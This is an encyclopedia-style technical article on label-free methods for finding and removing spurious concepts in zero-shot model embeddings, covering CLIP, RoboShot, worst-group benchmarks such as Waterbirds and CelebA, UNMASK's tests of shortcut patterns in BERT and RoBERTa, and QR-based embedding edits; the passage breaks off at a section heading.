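# Label-free discovery of spurious concepts in model representations

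## Zero-shot classification and spurious concepts

Label-free discovery of spurious concepts is a family of machine-learning methods that make a pretrained model more reliable without labelled examples. These models turn an image or a text into a vector, called an embedding, and classify it by comparing that vector with the vectors of the class names. They often make mistakes because the embedding also contains features that tend to accompany a class but don't define it, such as the water behind a duck. The methods look for such features, often by asking a language model to list them, and then weaken the matching part of the embedding. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) proposed one such method, RoboShot, in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*. For most tasks, it needs only a description of the task.

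### How CLIP chooses a class

Much of the experimental work uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each ends in a linear map into the same vector space. A batch of N real pairs gives N² possible image-text combinations. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N real pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N combinations. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one matching text and 32,767 non-matching ones.

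CLIP's training objective only requires matching a whole text to a whole image, so nothing in it separates a duck from the lake behind it. If texts about ducks mostly come with photographs of water, shifting the text vector for "duck" towards water raises the similarity of the real text-image pairs, and training will favour that shift.

To classify an image, the user writes one short text per class, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and encodes each text once. CLIP then encodes the image and computes its cosine similarity with every class text. A scaling factor and a softmax turn the similarities into probabilities, but neither changes which class comes out on top. With all vectors scaled to length one, the cosine is simply the inner product, and the rule for an image embedding $x$ and class embeddings $c^j$ is

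$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_j \; x^\top c^j .$$

The class texts therefore act as the weights of a linear classifier that needs no training. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. Accuracy depends somewhat on the wording of the texts. The default template added 1.3 points over bare class names, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5. Later models such as ALIGN and AltCLIP classify images by the same rule.

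In computer vision, zero-shot classification used to mean recognising categories absent from training. Radford and colleagues widened the term to cover datasets absent from training. The wider sense applies here, since CLIP was surely trained on many pictures of waterbirds.

### Concepts, groups and accuracy

A spurious concept is a feature that often occurs with a class in the data but does not define it, while a useful concept helps define the class. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models With Foundation Models*, which introduces RoboShot, calls these concepts "harmful" and "helpful". It gives the example of cows, which training images mostly show on pasture, so a model may associate "cow" with "green" and fail to recognize a cow at the beach. Whether a concept is spurious depends on the task. Pasture is spurious for identifying the animal but useful for sorting photographs by landscape,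 so identifying spurious concepts requires information about the task from outside the embedding.

To measure the damage, researchers divide the test examples into groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for each pair of a class and a value of the spurious attribute, so two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that the model classifies correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where it is lowest:

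$$\text{WG} = \min_g \; \text{acc}(g), \qquad \text{Gap} = \text{AVG} - \text{WG}.$$

Average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy in some groups. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way on two image tasks, it scored 97.3% and 94.8% on average but 60.0% and 41.1% in the worst group. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can also mislead, because a classifier that is equally poor in every group has a gap of zero. Computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing the class and group of every test example, even if the method under test used neither.

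### The benchmark datasets

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, the most common test in this literature, by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. The spurious attribute is the background, which is either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of each class appear against the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

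A zero-shot classifier never trains on those 4,795 images, so their skew can't cause its errors. Waterbirds is informative about CLIP only if the web image-text pairs CLIP trained on had a similar skew, and there is evidence that they did. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) found that images of landbirds on water were closer on average to the text for "waterbird" in CLIP's embedding space than images of waterbirds on land were. The distance measure it used accounts for the shape of each group's cloud of points.

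Average accuracy on Waterbirds is also less comparable between papers than it looks. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data, because their test set is balanced and their training set isn't. A classifier that uses only the background scores 95% with these weights but 50% as a plain share of test images. Its worst-group accuracy is zero either way. Some of the labels are also wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports separate results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

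CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The task is to say whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men are the rare group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The smallest group in the test set has only 180 of the 19,962 images, so one photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. *SegDebias* (2025) cites earlier findings that CLIP often relies on gendered facial features, such as the eyes or nose, when it predicts hair colour.

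Adila and colleagues add three more image datasets, in which the groups are defined differently. PACS has seven object classes, including dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles: art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. VLCS has five classes, such as bird, car and chair, in images from four older datasets, and the dataset of origin replaces the spurious attribute. CXR14 contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

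The groups in CXR14 are the two classes, so its worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the harder class. A gain there need not mean that the classifier relies less on any particular spurious concept. The paper's dataset table is also hard to reconcile with its results. It lists 20 images for the worst group in both VLCS and CXR14. Accuracy on 20 images can only be a multiple of 5%, but the paper reports scores such as 28.9%, so the scored groups must have been larger.

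### An embedding as a sum of concepts

To remove a concept from an embedding one has to suppose that it sits there as a separable part. Adila and colleagues assume that the embedding space contains concept vectors $z_1, \dots, z_k$, each of length one and all at right angles to each other, and that every embedding is a weighted sum of them. They sort the concepts into spurious, useful and neutral ones (they call the last "benign"):

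$$x = \sum_{\text{spurious}} \alpha_s z_s + \sum_{\text{useful}} \alpha_r z_r + \sum_{\text{neutral}} \alpha_b z_b .$$

Class embeddings have the same form, with weights $\beta_{i,j}$ for concept $i$ in class $j$. Because the concept vectors are at right angles, all the cross terms in an inner product vanish, and the contest between two classes comes down to

$$x^\top (c^1 - c^0) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, (\beta_{i,1} - \beta_{i,0}) .$$

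Each concept contributes separately to the choice between two classes. The size of its contribution depends on how strongly the concept is present in the image and how differently the two class texts weight it. For a landbird over water, the useful concepts favor "landbird" and the background favors "waterbird". The classifier errs when the background's contribution is larger. Shrinking that contribution below the bird's, or raising the bird's above it, therefore corrects the error without erasing the background completely.

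The formal statement is slightly inconsistent. It introduces the weights as non-negative, but the paper's theory later draws some of them from a bell curve around zero, which makes about half of those negative. Letting weights have either sign easily fixes this. Adila and colleagues tested whether real embeddings behave like these weighted sums, using five simple concepts: four colours and "square". They suspected that CLIP's vector for a single word mixes several concepts, so the vector for "land" would also contain some sky and some cattle. They therefore asked a language model for many related terms and averaged the embeddings, hoping the shared concept would remain and the others would cancel out. For each concept, they collected 100 images from a web search, discarded the noisy ones by eye, and compared the rest with the single-word and averaged vectors. The averaged vector was closer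 to the images in all five cases, but only by 0.004 to 0.016 in cosine similarity, from starting values between 0.21 and 0.24.

The additive picture predicts this improvement, but that is weak support, because averaging text embeddings also helped Radford and colleagues on ImageNet without any theory of concepts. The test also doesn't examine the right angles or the division into three kinds. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) provides better evidence. It breaks CLIP's image embeddings into learned concepts and rebuilds them without the spurious ones. On Waterbirds, leaving out the background concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6% and narrowed the gap by 17.8%. So at least some background concepts are separable enough to remove while keeping a working classifier.

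### What "without labels" can mean

The older remedy for spurious correlations was to train with labels for them. Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

Each training example needs a class label and a group label. With these labels and a penalty on large weights strong enough to stop the network from memorising the training set, worst-group accuracy reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. The group labels don't have to be fully accurate. One CelebA experiment replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, and worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty.

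Later methods need progressively fewer kinds of labels, and "label-free" has come to cover different requirements. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) has a column in its results table showing whether each method used group labels in training, validation or both. Among methods that train on class labels, *SAGE* (2026) singles out MaskTune as one that needs no prior knowledge of the groups. Others don't use class labels either. *SAGE* (2025), a different method with the same acronym, reports that TIE\* uses text prompts about the spurious attribute to guess its value for each image. Someone still has to write those prompts, so a label-free method can still depend on a person who knows what is spurious.

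RoboShot needs no training images, not even unlabelled ones. It edits each test embedding separately, using only the class names and a language model's answers about the task. For two of the four datasets in the text experiments, however, Adila and colleagues took the spurious concepts from existing annotations of demographic mentions. Despite its name, their second method, label-free adaptation (LFA), uses some labels. They train it on unlabelled images but choose the final model using a labelled validation set of as few as 100 examples.

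The kind of edit RoboShot makes predates all of these methods. Researchers have been removing unwanted directions from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, since at least 2016. This work often needed no labelled data, but Adila and colleagues point out that it either targeted a fixed concept such as gender or relied on concept annotations, and that finding the right concept for a new task took expertise and manual work. Group DRO also requires people to name the concept first, since they must decide that the background matters before they can record it for 4,795 bird photographs.

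## Asking a language model which concepts are spurious or useful

RoboShot uses a language model to decide which concepts are spurious and which are useful. The model receives only the class names and a question, without images, test examples or information about the classifier. For Waterbirds, Adila and colleagues asked, "What are the biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds?" The answers were pairs such as "water background" and "land background". They also asked for the birds' true characteristics and got pairs such as "short beak" and "long beak". RoboShot treats every answer to the first question as spurious and every answer to the second as useful.

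RoboShot needs pairs because it later turns the difference between two descriptions into one direction in the embedding space. It doesn't matter which beak length is matched to which bird, because removing or amplifying a direction works the same way if the direction is reversed. But beak length does have to separate the classes, and it does so only imperfectly, since some landbirds, such as hummingbirds, have long beaks. With more than two classes, RoboShot pairs the answers for every two classes, so the five classes in VLCS make ten pairings.

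For the image datasets, the task description is just the class names, inserted into two fixed ChatGPT prompts, "List the biased/spurious differences between [classes]." and "List the true visual differences between [classes]." The prompts for two of the text datasets also mention the kind of text. ChatGPT was asked for biased differences between good and bad Amazon reviews for one, and between comments about women and comments about men for the other. Adila and colleagues never asked for useful concepts in the text experiments because they found the line between spurious and useful harder to draw for text than for images.

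Nobody has to name the background in advance, but someone still has to write the text that describes each class. CelebA's labels are "blond" and "not blond", but the class texts given to CLIP are "person with blond hair" and "person with dark hair", so someone with red or grey hair fits neither text well.

The question also limits which concepts the language model can return, because it is about how the classes differ, and some groups in the benchmarks are unrelated to those differences. In PACS, for example, the groups are four styles, and a language model is unlikely to mention sketches when the question is about dogs and guitars. If RoboShot raises worst-group accuracy on PACS, it probably does so without the language model having named the styles.

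### The comparison of four language models

Adila and colleagues tested whether the choice of language model matters by using answers from ChatGPT, Flan-T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA to edit the embeddings of one classifier, CLIP ViT-B/32. The prompts also differed between models. They gave LLaMA instructions much like ChatGPT's, but about one class at a time, and gave Flan-T5 and GPT-2 sentence openings to complete. The openings for spurious concepts were "[class] typically" and "[class] usually", and the six for useful concepts included "[class] are", "Typical characteristic of [class]" and "Stereotype of [class]".

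None of these openings specifies that the concepts should be spurious. "[class] typically" was used to collect spurious concepts and "Typical characteristic of [class]" to collect useful ones, though the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. Stereotypes also seem to fit the spurious list better than the useful one. So with these two models, the split between spurious and useful concepts depended little on any judgement in the answers.

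The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Source of the answers | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited CLIP) | 27.9 | 72.7 | 82.1 | 20.5 |
| ChatGPT | 54.4 | 80.5 | 86.3 | 33.0 |
| Flan-T5 | 32.4 | 68.2 | 80.3 | 20.5 |
| GPT-2 | 39.9 | 74.1 | 74.0 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA | 36.5 | 82.0 | 71.9 | 18.2 |

ChatGPT's answers raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, by between 4.2 and 26.5 points. With the three weaker language models, RoboShot beat the unedited classifier in six of 12 results, tied with it in one and did worse in five, which only partly supports the paper's claim that RoboShot still beats the classifier with weaker models. All three did worse than the unedited classifier on PACS, LLaMA by more than 10 points. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy rose by 12.8 points with ChatGPT's answers, 2.7 with GPT-2's and 1.4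 with LLaMA's, and fell by 0.5 with Flan-T5's. Flan-T5's answers also lowered average accuracy on every dataset.

Model strength doesn't fully explain the results either. LLaMA's answers did better than ChatGPT's on CelebA, and GPT-2, the oldest of the four models, did better than Flan-T5 on three datasets. Because the prompts differed, the table compares pairs of model and prompt. It also doesn't show how much the scores would have changed with a second set of answers from the same model.

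All four models date from 2023 or earlier. A current model would probably write a better list with less guidance in the prompt. But part of the difficulty doesn't depend on how much the language model knows.

### Associations the classifier may not use

A language model can list what people commonly associate with a class, because its training text contains many such associations. But RoboShot's question includes no information about whether CLIP relies on any of them. The list can therefore include a concept that the classifier doesn't use, and removing it doesn't help and may take away useful information that shares its direction. The list can also miss a concept that the classifier does use, especially one that nobody would think to write about, and the errors from that concept remain.

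Adila and Sala partly acknowledge this. They describe the answers as a proxy for the spurious and useful components, which no one can observe directly, and as priors inherent to the task. But a prior about the task is the same for every classifier, even though classifiers differ. On CelebA, removing the spurious concepts without amplifying any useful ones raised worst-group accuracy by 8.8 points for CLIP ViT-B/32 and lowered it by 4.1 points for AltCLIP. AltCLIP may not have relied on the named concepts, or its embedding may mix those concepts more closely with hair colour. The accuracies alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

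Even when a language model correctly identifies a spurious attribute, its wording can affect how well a method that uses the answer works. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* has a variant, DAT\*, that builds a reference for each group from texts naming the spurious attribute. Its results changed little with the sentence template, but noticeably with the phrasing of the attribute.

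### UNMASK: testing the proposals on the classifier

An obvious remedy is to check each proposed concept against the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) do this for text in *UNMASK*. They applied their procedure to BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models, after training both as classifiers with class labels, so the setting isn't zero-shot. Their main task was natural language inference on the MNLI dataset. Each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). The task is a good test because earlier research had established some of the shortcuts these models take. They tend to predict "entailment" when the sentences share many words and "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains "not".

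The procedure starts by giving GPT-4o 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels but with a definition of the task. For each batch, GPT-4o proposes up to five surface patterns that recur in the texts but aren't needed for the right answer. It writes each pattern in words and as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. The code for negation, for example, checks whether the hypothesis contains "no", "never", "didn't" or another word from a fixed list. Code gives the same result every time, but a language model may not. When Ravuru and Srivastava had another language model, Qwen3-32B, judge whether a pattern was present, it agreed with the code in 93.9% of cases, but in only 84.8% when the pattern combined several conditions.

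GPT-4o produced 625 proposals for MNLI. Qwen3-32B then looked for code that didn't match its description, and GPT-4o rewrote that code. After this repair and two rounds of merging near-duplicates, 172 patterns remained.

The next step was a statistical filter, which needs class labels. For each pattern and class, it computes an odds ratio, the odds of the class when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A pattern had to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test corrected for multiple comparisons, then meet both criteria again on a held-out 30% of the examples. The filter also dropped patterns that occur in more than 90% of a class's examples, since these may help define the class. Ravuru and Srivastava ranked the rest by odds ratio, frequency and precision and kept the top ten.

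Each of these ten patterns is correlated with a class in the data, but a classifier trained on the data may still ignore it. A quick screening step uses examples that contain the pattern but don't belong to the associated class. A pattern goes on to the main test if the classifier predicts the associated class more often for these examples than for examples without the pattern, and all ten patterns met this condition.

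For the main test, GPT-4o edits a text so that the pattern disappears and the correct answer stays the same. In one case, the hypothesis said that "no one knows this construction style", and the edited version said that "this construction style is unknown". The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B works out the right answer for the edited text without seeing the original label, and the procedure rejects the edit if the two disagree. For every accepted pair of an original text $x$ and an edited text $x^{\text{cf}}$, the test measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated class $y_k$ moves:

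$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x^{\text{cf}}) - p(y_k \mid x) .$$

The classifier counts as using the pattern if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from two tasks and found that 94 preserved the right answer and 98 removed the pattern.

BERT used nine of the ten patterns by this standard and RoBERTa used six. The table shows some of them, with the change in BERT's probability in percentage points.

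| Pattern | Associated class | Odds ratio | Change | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Used | Used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Used | Used |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Used | Used |
| "Is", "are", "was" or "there" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Used | Not used |
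| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not shown | Not shown |

The difference between the two classifiers is good evidence that a list of common associations isn't enough. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same data, yet BERT used three patterns that RoBERTa didn't. For those three, RoBERTa's average change stayed below 3 points in all three training runs.

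Ravuru and Srivastava draw a similar lesson from the last row, which has the highest odds ratio. They read the result as a sign that neither model uses the pattern, though they acknowledge that the test had little statistical power. This is less convincing, because the test could easily have missed a real effect. The pattern is rare, so the test had only 27 pairs of texts, compared with 421 for negation words. BERT's probability still fell by 7.4 points, almost as much as it did for negation words.

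When several patterns occur in one text, GPT-4o's edit removes them together, so the measured change is an upper bound on what any one of them contributes.

#### A pattern can be used without being spurious

The test shows whether a classifier uses a pattern, but UNMASK still depends largely on GPT-4o's first judgement to decide whether that pattern is spurious. Two other tasks show how difficult this is to judge.

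In sentiment classification, the filter passed ten patterns for each of two sets of film reviews, nearly all of them lists of words such as "terrible" or "superb". Only 13 of these 20 patterns appeared in enough texts to be tested, and BERT used none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the task measures. The edits keep the sentiment of the review intact, so BERT can presumably detect it from the rest of the text. This experiment used one classifier and one training run.

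CivilComments is a set of online comments that people labelled as toxic or not, and classifiers trained on it are known to associate mentions of certain groups with toxicity. UNMASK's ten patterns covered all of the eight demographic identities recorded in the dataset except "male" and "female", though it had no access to those records. Both classifiers used all ten patterns, and the largest effect, a fall of about 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are evidence of toxicity much as "terrible" is evidence of a bad review, so it's hard to call them spurious. Yet the patterns passed the test here and failed it in the sentiment task, so passing doesn't separate spurious patterns from useful ones.

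#### Where the gains come from

The Python tests can also sort the training examples into groups, which can replace the group labels that robust training usually needs. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer of each classifier on examples balanced across these groups, a technique called deep feature reweighting. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. In earlier work, the same technique had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand. For natural language inference, a different training method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set where relying on word overlap leads to wrong answers. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points.

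With the same retraining method, BERT reached 65.1% on CivilComments using groups made from GPT-4o's unchecked proposals, 6.7 points below the full procedure. The statistical filter accounts for most of that difference, since using all ten patterns that passed it gave 70.7%. Dropping the one pattern that failed a stricter version of the editing test added only 1.2 points, well within the variation between training runs. The filter needs class labels, which someone using a zero-shot classifier doesn't have.

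The ranking also depends on the retraining method. With product of experts, which trains the classifier alongside a simple model given only the shortcuts, UNMASK's patterns gave 66.0%, while a list of the ten words most strongly associated with a label gave 69.3%.

UNMASK is label-free only in a narrow sense. GPT-4o makes its proposals without labels, but Ravuru and Srivastava describe the 5,000 examples as balanced, and balancing them by class would require labels. Every later stage uses class labels, though no stage uses group labels until the final evaluation.

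Ravuru and Srivastava also repeated the proposals and the filter on MNLI with gpt-oss-120b, a newer open-weights model, in place of GPT-4o. It proposed nine of GPT-4o's final ten patterns, and the two final lists shared eight patterns, according to Qwen3-32B. The new list lacked two of the patterns that combine conditions on both sentences, which are the hardest to find by counting words. GPT-4o-mini did worse in preliminary trials, producing vague descriptions and faulty code. So capable models from different releases seem to produce mostly the same patterns, at least when given examples. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't rerun the editing test with the new list.

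They also tried the first two stages on RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences between AI responses. In its "Focus" section, people tended to reject responses with more than 300 words or more than three bullet points. In another section, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the filter. These results describe only the data, because there was no classifier to test.

#### The same idea for images

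A line of Python can test whether a text contains the word "never", but it can't test whether a photo shows water behind a duck or, as Ravuru and Srivastava point out, capture a text's topic or style. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses generated images instead. Its agent, SAIA, forms a hypothesis about what a vision model responds to, such as that its score for "teddy bear" is higher in educational settings. It then writes prompts for two sets of images, one showing teddy bears in such settings and the other showing them elsewhere, and varies everything else within each set. If the model's scores don't match the prediction, the agent looks for attributes that might explain the discrepancy and tries again, for at most ten rounds. This brings the hypothesis closer to the model's behavior. As with UNMASK, someone still has to decide whether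 the model should rely on the attribute, in this case whether a classroom should raise the score for "teddy bear".

### Useful concepts and the dispute over random words

*Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (Menon and Vondrick, 2022) uses GPT-3 to generate useful concepts, as short descriptors of each class, and classifies images with CLIP using those descriptors. Adila and colleagues describe a class's score in this method as a sum of the scores for texts that include its descriptors. For example, a photograph of a duck could receive separate scores for webbed feet and a flat bill. The method does not change the image embedding, and it aims to improve overall accuracy without special attention to the worst group.

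Having a language model describe the classes improves CLIP's accuracy slightly. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) reports 62.07% for plain CLIP, 63.23% for Menon and Vondrick's method and 64.34% for CuPL, both of which use such descriptions.

*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) questioned whether the meaning of the descriptions contributes anything. It replaced GPT-3's descriptors with random words or random characters, a method called WaffleCLIP. Across eleven image classification benchmarks, the random versions did as well as GPT-3's detailed descriptors or better. The kind of randomness made little difference. With CLIP ViT-B/32, random words averaged 58.2% accuracy and random characters 58.6%, and four pairs of random descriptors were enough for a competitive gain.

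Averaging may be part of the explanation. Combining the texts for a class's several descriptors evens out the quirks of any single one. Averaging also helped Radford and colleagues, whose templates contain no details specific to any class. *Waffling around for Performance* found that CLIP-like models make poor use of detailed descriptors but better use of broad, high-level concepts supplied by a language model.

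*Black Sheep in the Herd* complicates this by testing which descriptors improve accuracy. Removing the ones it identified as spurious lowered Menon and Vondrick's method from 63.23% to 62.49%, a loss of almost two thirds of its advantage over plain CLIP. CuPL fell from 64.34% to 63.45% and lost about two fifths of its advantage. So the content of some descriptors did affect accuracy, and some of that content was spurious. Spurious descriptors can help on ordinary photographs because these contain the same correlations as the training data. *Black Sheep in the Herd* also claims that CLIP nearly ignores the remaining descriptors, but the CuPL results don't support this, since CuPL kept more than half of its gain without the spurious ones.

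RoboShot's list of supposedly useful concepts can easily contain spurious ones, because a model asked to describe a duck may well mention the pond. The prompt's request for "true visual differences" is meant to prevent this, but RoboShot doesn't check whether it worked, and it amplifies any spurious concept in the list. Detailed features may also be hard for CLIP to use. Adila and colleagues concluded from their analysis that useful concepts were difficult to extract for Waterbirds and easier for CelebA, where a language model can describe the relevant features more readily. However, more specific terms for the objects consistently raised DAT\*'s worst-group accuracy, which is some evidence that detail can help.

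The finding about random words doesn't directly apply to RoboShot, which takes the difference between two descriptions. Whatever the descriptions share, including any benefit of having more text, tends to cancel out. RoboShot also reached 54.4% on Waterbirds with ChatGPT's answers but only 32.4% with Flan-T5's, which suggests that the content of the answers matters. *Waffling around for Performance* recommends random descriptors as a sanity check for any method that queries an outside model. Adila and colleagues varied the language model, the number of answers and the steps of the edit, but they didn't run RoboShot on pairs of random words.

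## Turning descriptions into directions in the embedding space

A language model's answer is a phrase, and the edit needs a vector. RoboShot passes the two phrases of a pair, $s^1$ and $s^2$, through the classifier's own text encoder $g$, subtracts one embedding from the other and scales the result to length one:

$$v = \frac{g(s^1) - g(s^2)}{\lVert g(s^1) - g(s^2) \rVert} .$$

If the phrases are "water background" and "land background", an image's component along this direction, $x^\top v$, is proportional to $x^\top g(s^1) - x^\top g(s^2)$. It is positive when the image matches "water background" better and negative when it matches "land background" better. The direction is therefore a zero-shot classifier for the background, built the same way as the one for the birds.

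### Why a difference

Adila and colleagues don't explain why they subtract, but a reason follows from their treatment of embeddings as weighted sums of concepts. The weight of each concept in $v$ is proportional to the difference between its weights in the two phrases, so concepts with equal weight in both cancel. Here that includes the idea of a background and whatever marks a vector as a text embedding.

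Text embeddings have a large component in common. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 5,000 embeddings from CLIP's text encoder with one another and found an average cosine similarity of 0.51. Random directions in a 512-dimensional space would average about zero. For vectors of length one, the average cosine similarity is also the squared length of their mean, so the common component accounts for about half the squared length of a typical text embedding. Removing the direction of a single description from an image embedding would therefore also remove whatever lies along the common component, whether or not the image shows water.

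*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) uses the embedding of one prompt at a time, such as "a photo with a water background", without subtracting the embedding of another prompt. Its method, TIE, shifts image embeddings by a set distance along that vector instead of removing a component.

Subtraction has drawbacks too. If the unit-length embeddings of two phrases have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their difference has length 0.45, and scaling it to length one more than doubles the effect of any quirk of wording. The difference also keeps everything else that distinguishes the phrases, such as any association with cattle in the embedding of "land".

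### Overlapping vectors and QR decomposition

One question usually yields several pairs, and the resulting vectors overlap, necessarily so when there are more than two classes. For example, if the language model gives one description for each of three classes, with embeddings $a$, $b$ and $c$, then $(a - b) + (b - c) = a - c$, so the third difference is already in the span of the first two. The seven classes in PACS make 21 pairs, but with one description per class the differences span at most six dimensions.

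RoboShot therefore replaces the vectors with an orthonormal basis, a set of vectors of length one at right angles to each other that spans the same space. It does this separately for the spurious and the useful concepts, using QR decomposition. This standard procedure writes the matrix of vectors as a product of an orthonormal matrix $Q$ and a triangular matrix $R$. One way to compute $Q$ is to keep the first vector, subtract from each later vector its components along the basis vectors already found, and rescale what remains:

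$$q_k = \frac{v_k - \sum_{i<k} (q_i^\top v_k)\, q_i}{\big\lVert v_k - \sum_{i<k} (q_i^\top v_k)\, q_i \big\rVert} .$$

With this basis, removal clears the whole space that the vectors span, and amplification doubles every component in that space exactly once.

However, QR weights every direction equally. If most answers are about water and one is about something irrelevant, the irrelevant direction counts as much as water. QR also amplifies small differences between near-duplicates. When two unit vectors are 10° apart, the part of the second that is orthogonal to the first has a length of 0.17, and QR scales it up almost sixfold, even if it reflects only a difference in phrasing.

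*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) introduces DIAL, a method meant to limit this noise before QR is applied. DIAL weights each vector by how well it agrees with the average direction, then discards the vectors with the lowest weights. Only the discarding can change the result, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change the basis QR produces.

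#### The test without QR

Adila and colleagues reran RoboShot with the original overlapping vectors. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for CLIP ViT-B/32 with each step of the edit alone and with both.

| Dataset | Removal, QR | Removal, no QR | Amplification, QR | Amplification, no QR | Both, QR | Both, no QR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.4 | 58.3 | 30.2 | 31.2 | 54.4 | 62.5 |
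| CelebA | 81.5 | 81.6 | 71.3 | 73.2 | 80.5 | 83.5 |
| PACS | 83.7 | 82.9 | 84.2 | 37.8 | 86.3 | 33.0 |
| VLCS | 22.7 | 20.5 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 33.0 | 0.0 |

On PACS and VLCS, which have more than two classes, RoboShot fails without QR. With both removal and amplification, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.0% on PACS and to zero on VLCS, where average accuracy also dropped from 76.5% to 30.7%. None of the other three models got above 12% worst-group accuracy on either dataset. Removal alone changed little, so amplification caused the drop.

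The paper's explanation is that amplification repeatedly pushes an embedding in similar directions. Each amplification doubles the component along one vector, so 21 of them multiply volume by $2^{21}$. If all 21 vectors lie within six dimensions, the average stretch per dimension is $2^{21/6}$, or about 11, compared with 2 for an orthonormal basis. Using several descriptions per class would produce even more pairs. Removal cannot cause this growth because it never makes an embedding longer before rescaling.

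The results for two classes are harder to explain. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 8.1 points higher without QR, but average accuracy was lower for all four models, by between 3.4 and 14.2 points. Adila and colleagues had expected QR to help there too, and suggest that the language model's answers already gave nearly orthogonal vectors. But QR would have barely changed such vectors or the resulting accuracies, so the vectors must have overlapped considerably.

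Overcorrection may partly explain these results. Removing two overlapping vectors one after the other doesn't remove everything in the plane they span. If they are 60° apart and the true concept lies halfway between them, an eighth of the concept remains, with its sign reversed. The embedding of a landbird over water would then slightly resemble that of a landbird over land. This would raise accuracy for the group whose background used to be misleading and lower it for the groups whose background used to help. That fits ViT-B/32, whose worst-group accuracy rose while its average accuracy fell, but both fell for ALIGN and AltCLIP.

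With both steps applied, worst-group accuracy was higher without QR in five of the nine combinations of a model and a two-class dataset, and lower in the other four. QR therefore has no consistent advantage for worst-group accuracy with two classes, though it preserved average accuracy on Waterbirds. Amplification requires QR when there are more than two classes.

### The number of directions

More answers should help as long as they cover concepts that earlier answers missed. On real data, Adila and colleagues found that average and worst-group accuracy both rose almost linearly with the number of directions. Their theory predicts that the gains stop once the directions span all the spurious and useful concepts.

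In a test on artificial data with a known number of concepts, accuracy improved until the number of directions matched the number of concepts, as the theory predicts. The data had 2,500 examples in each of four groups, and the embeddings had 36 dimensions, 12 each for spurious, useful and neutral concepts. The researchers added directions one at a time until each spurious and useful concept had its own, and then drew new directions for concepts already covered.

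The straight line on real data suggests that the language model's answers didn't cover everything that mattered, but a longer list might not keep helping. Each vector in the artificial data was built from a genuine concept with noise added. A language model asked for a thirtieth difference between waterbirds and landbirds may have no genuine ones left to give, and QR would weight that answer as heavily as the first.

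### Averaging many phrases

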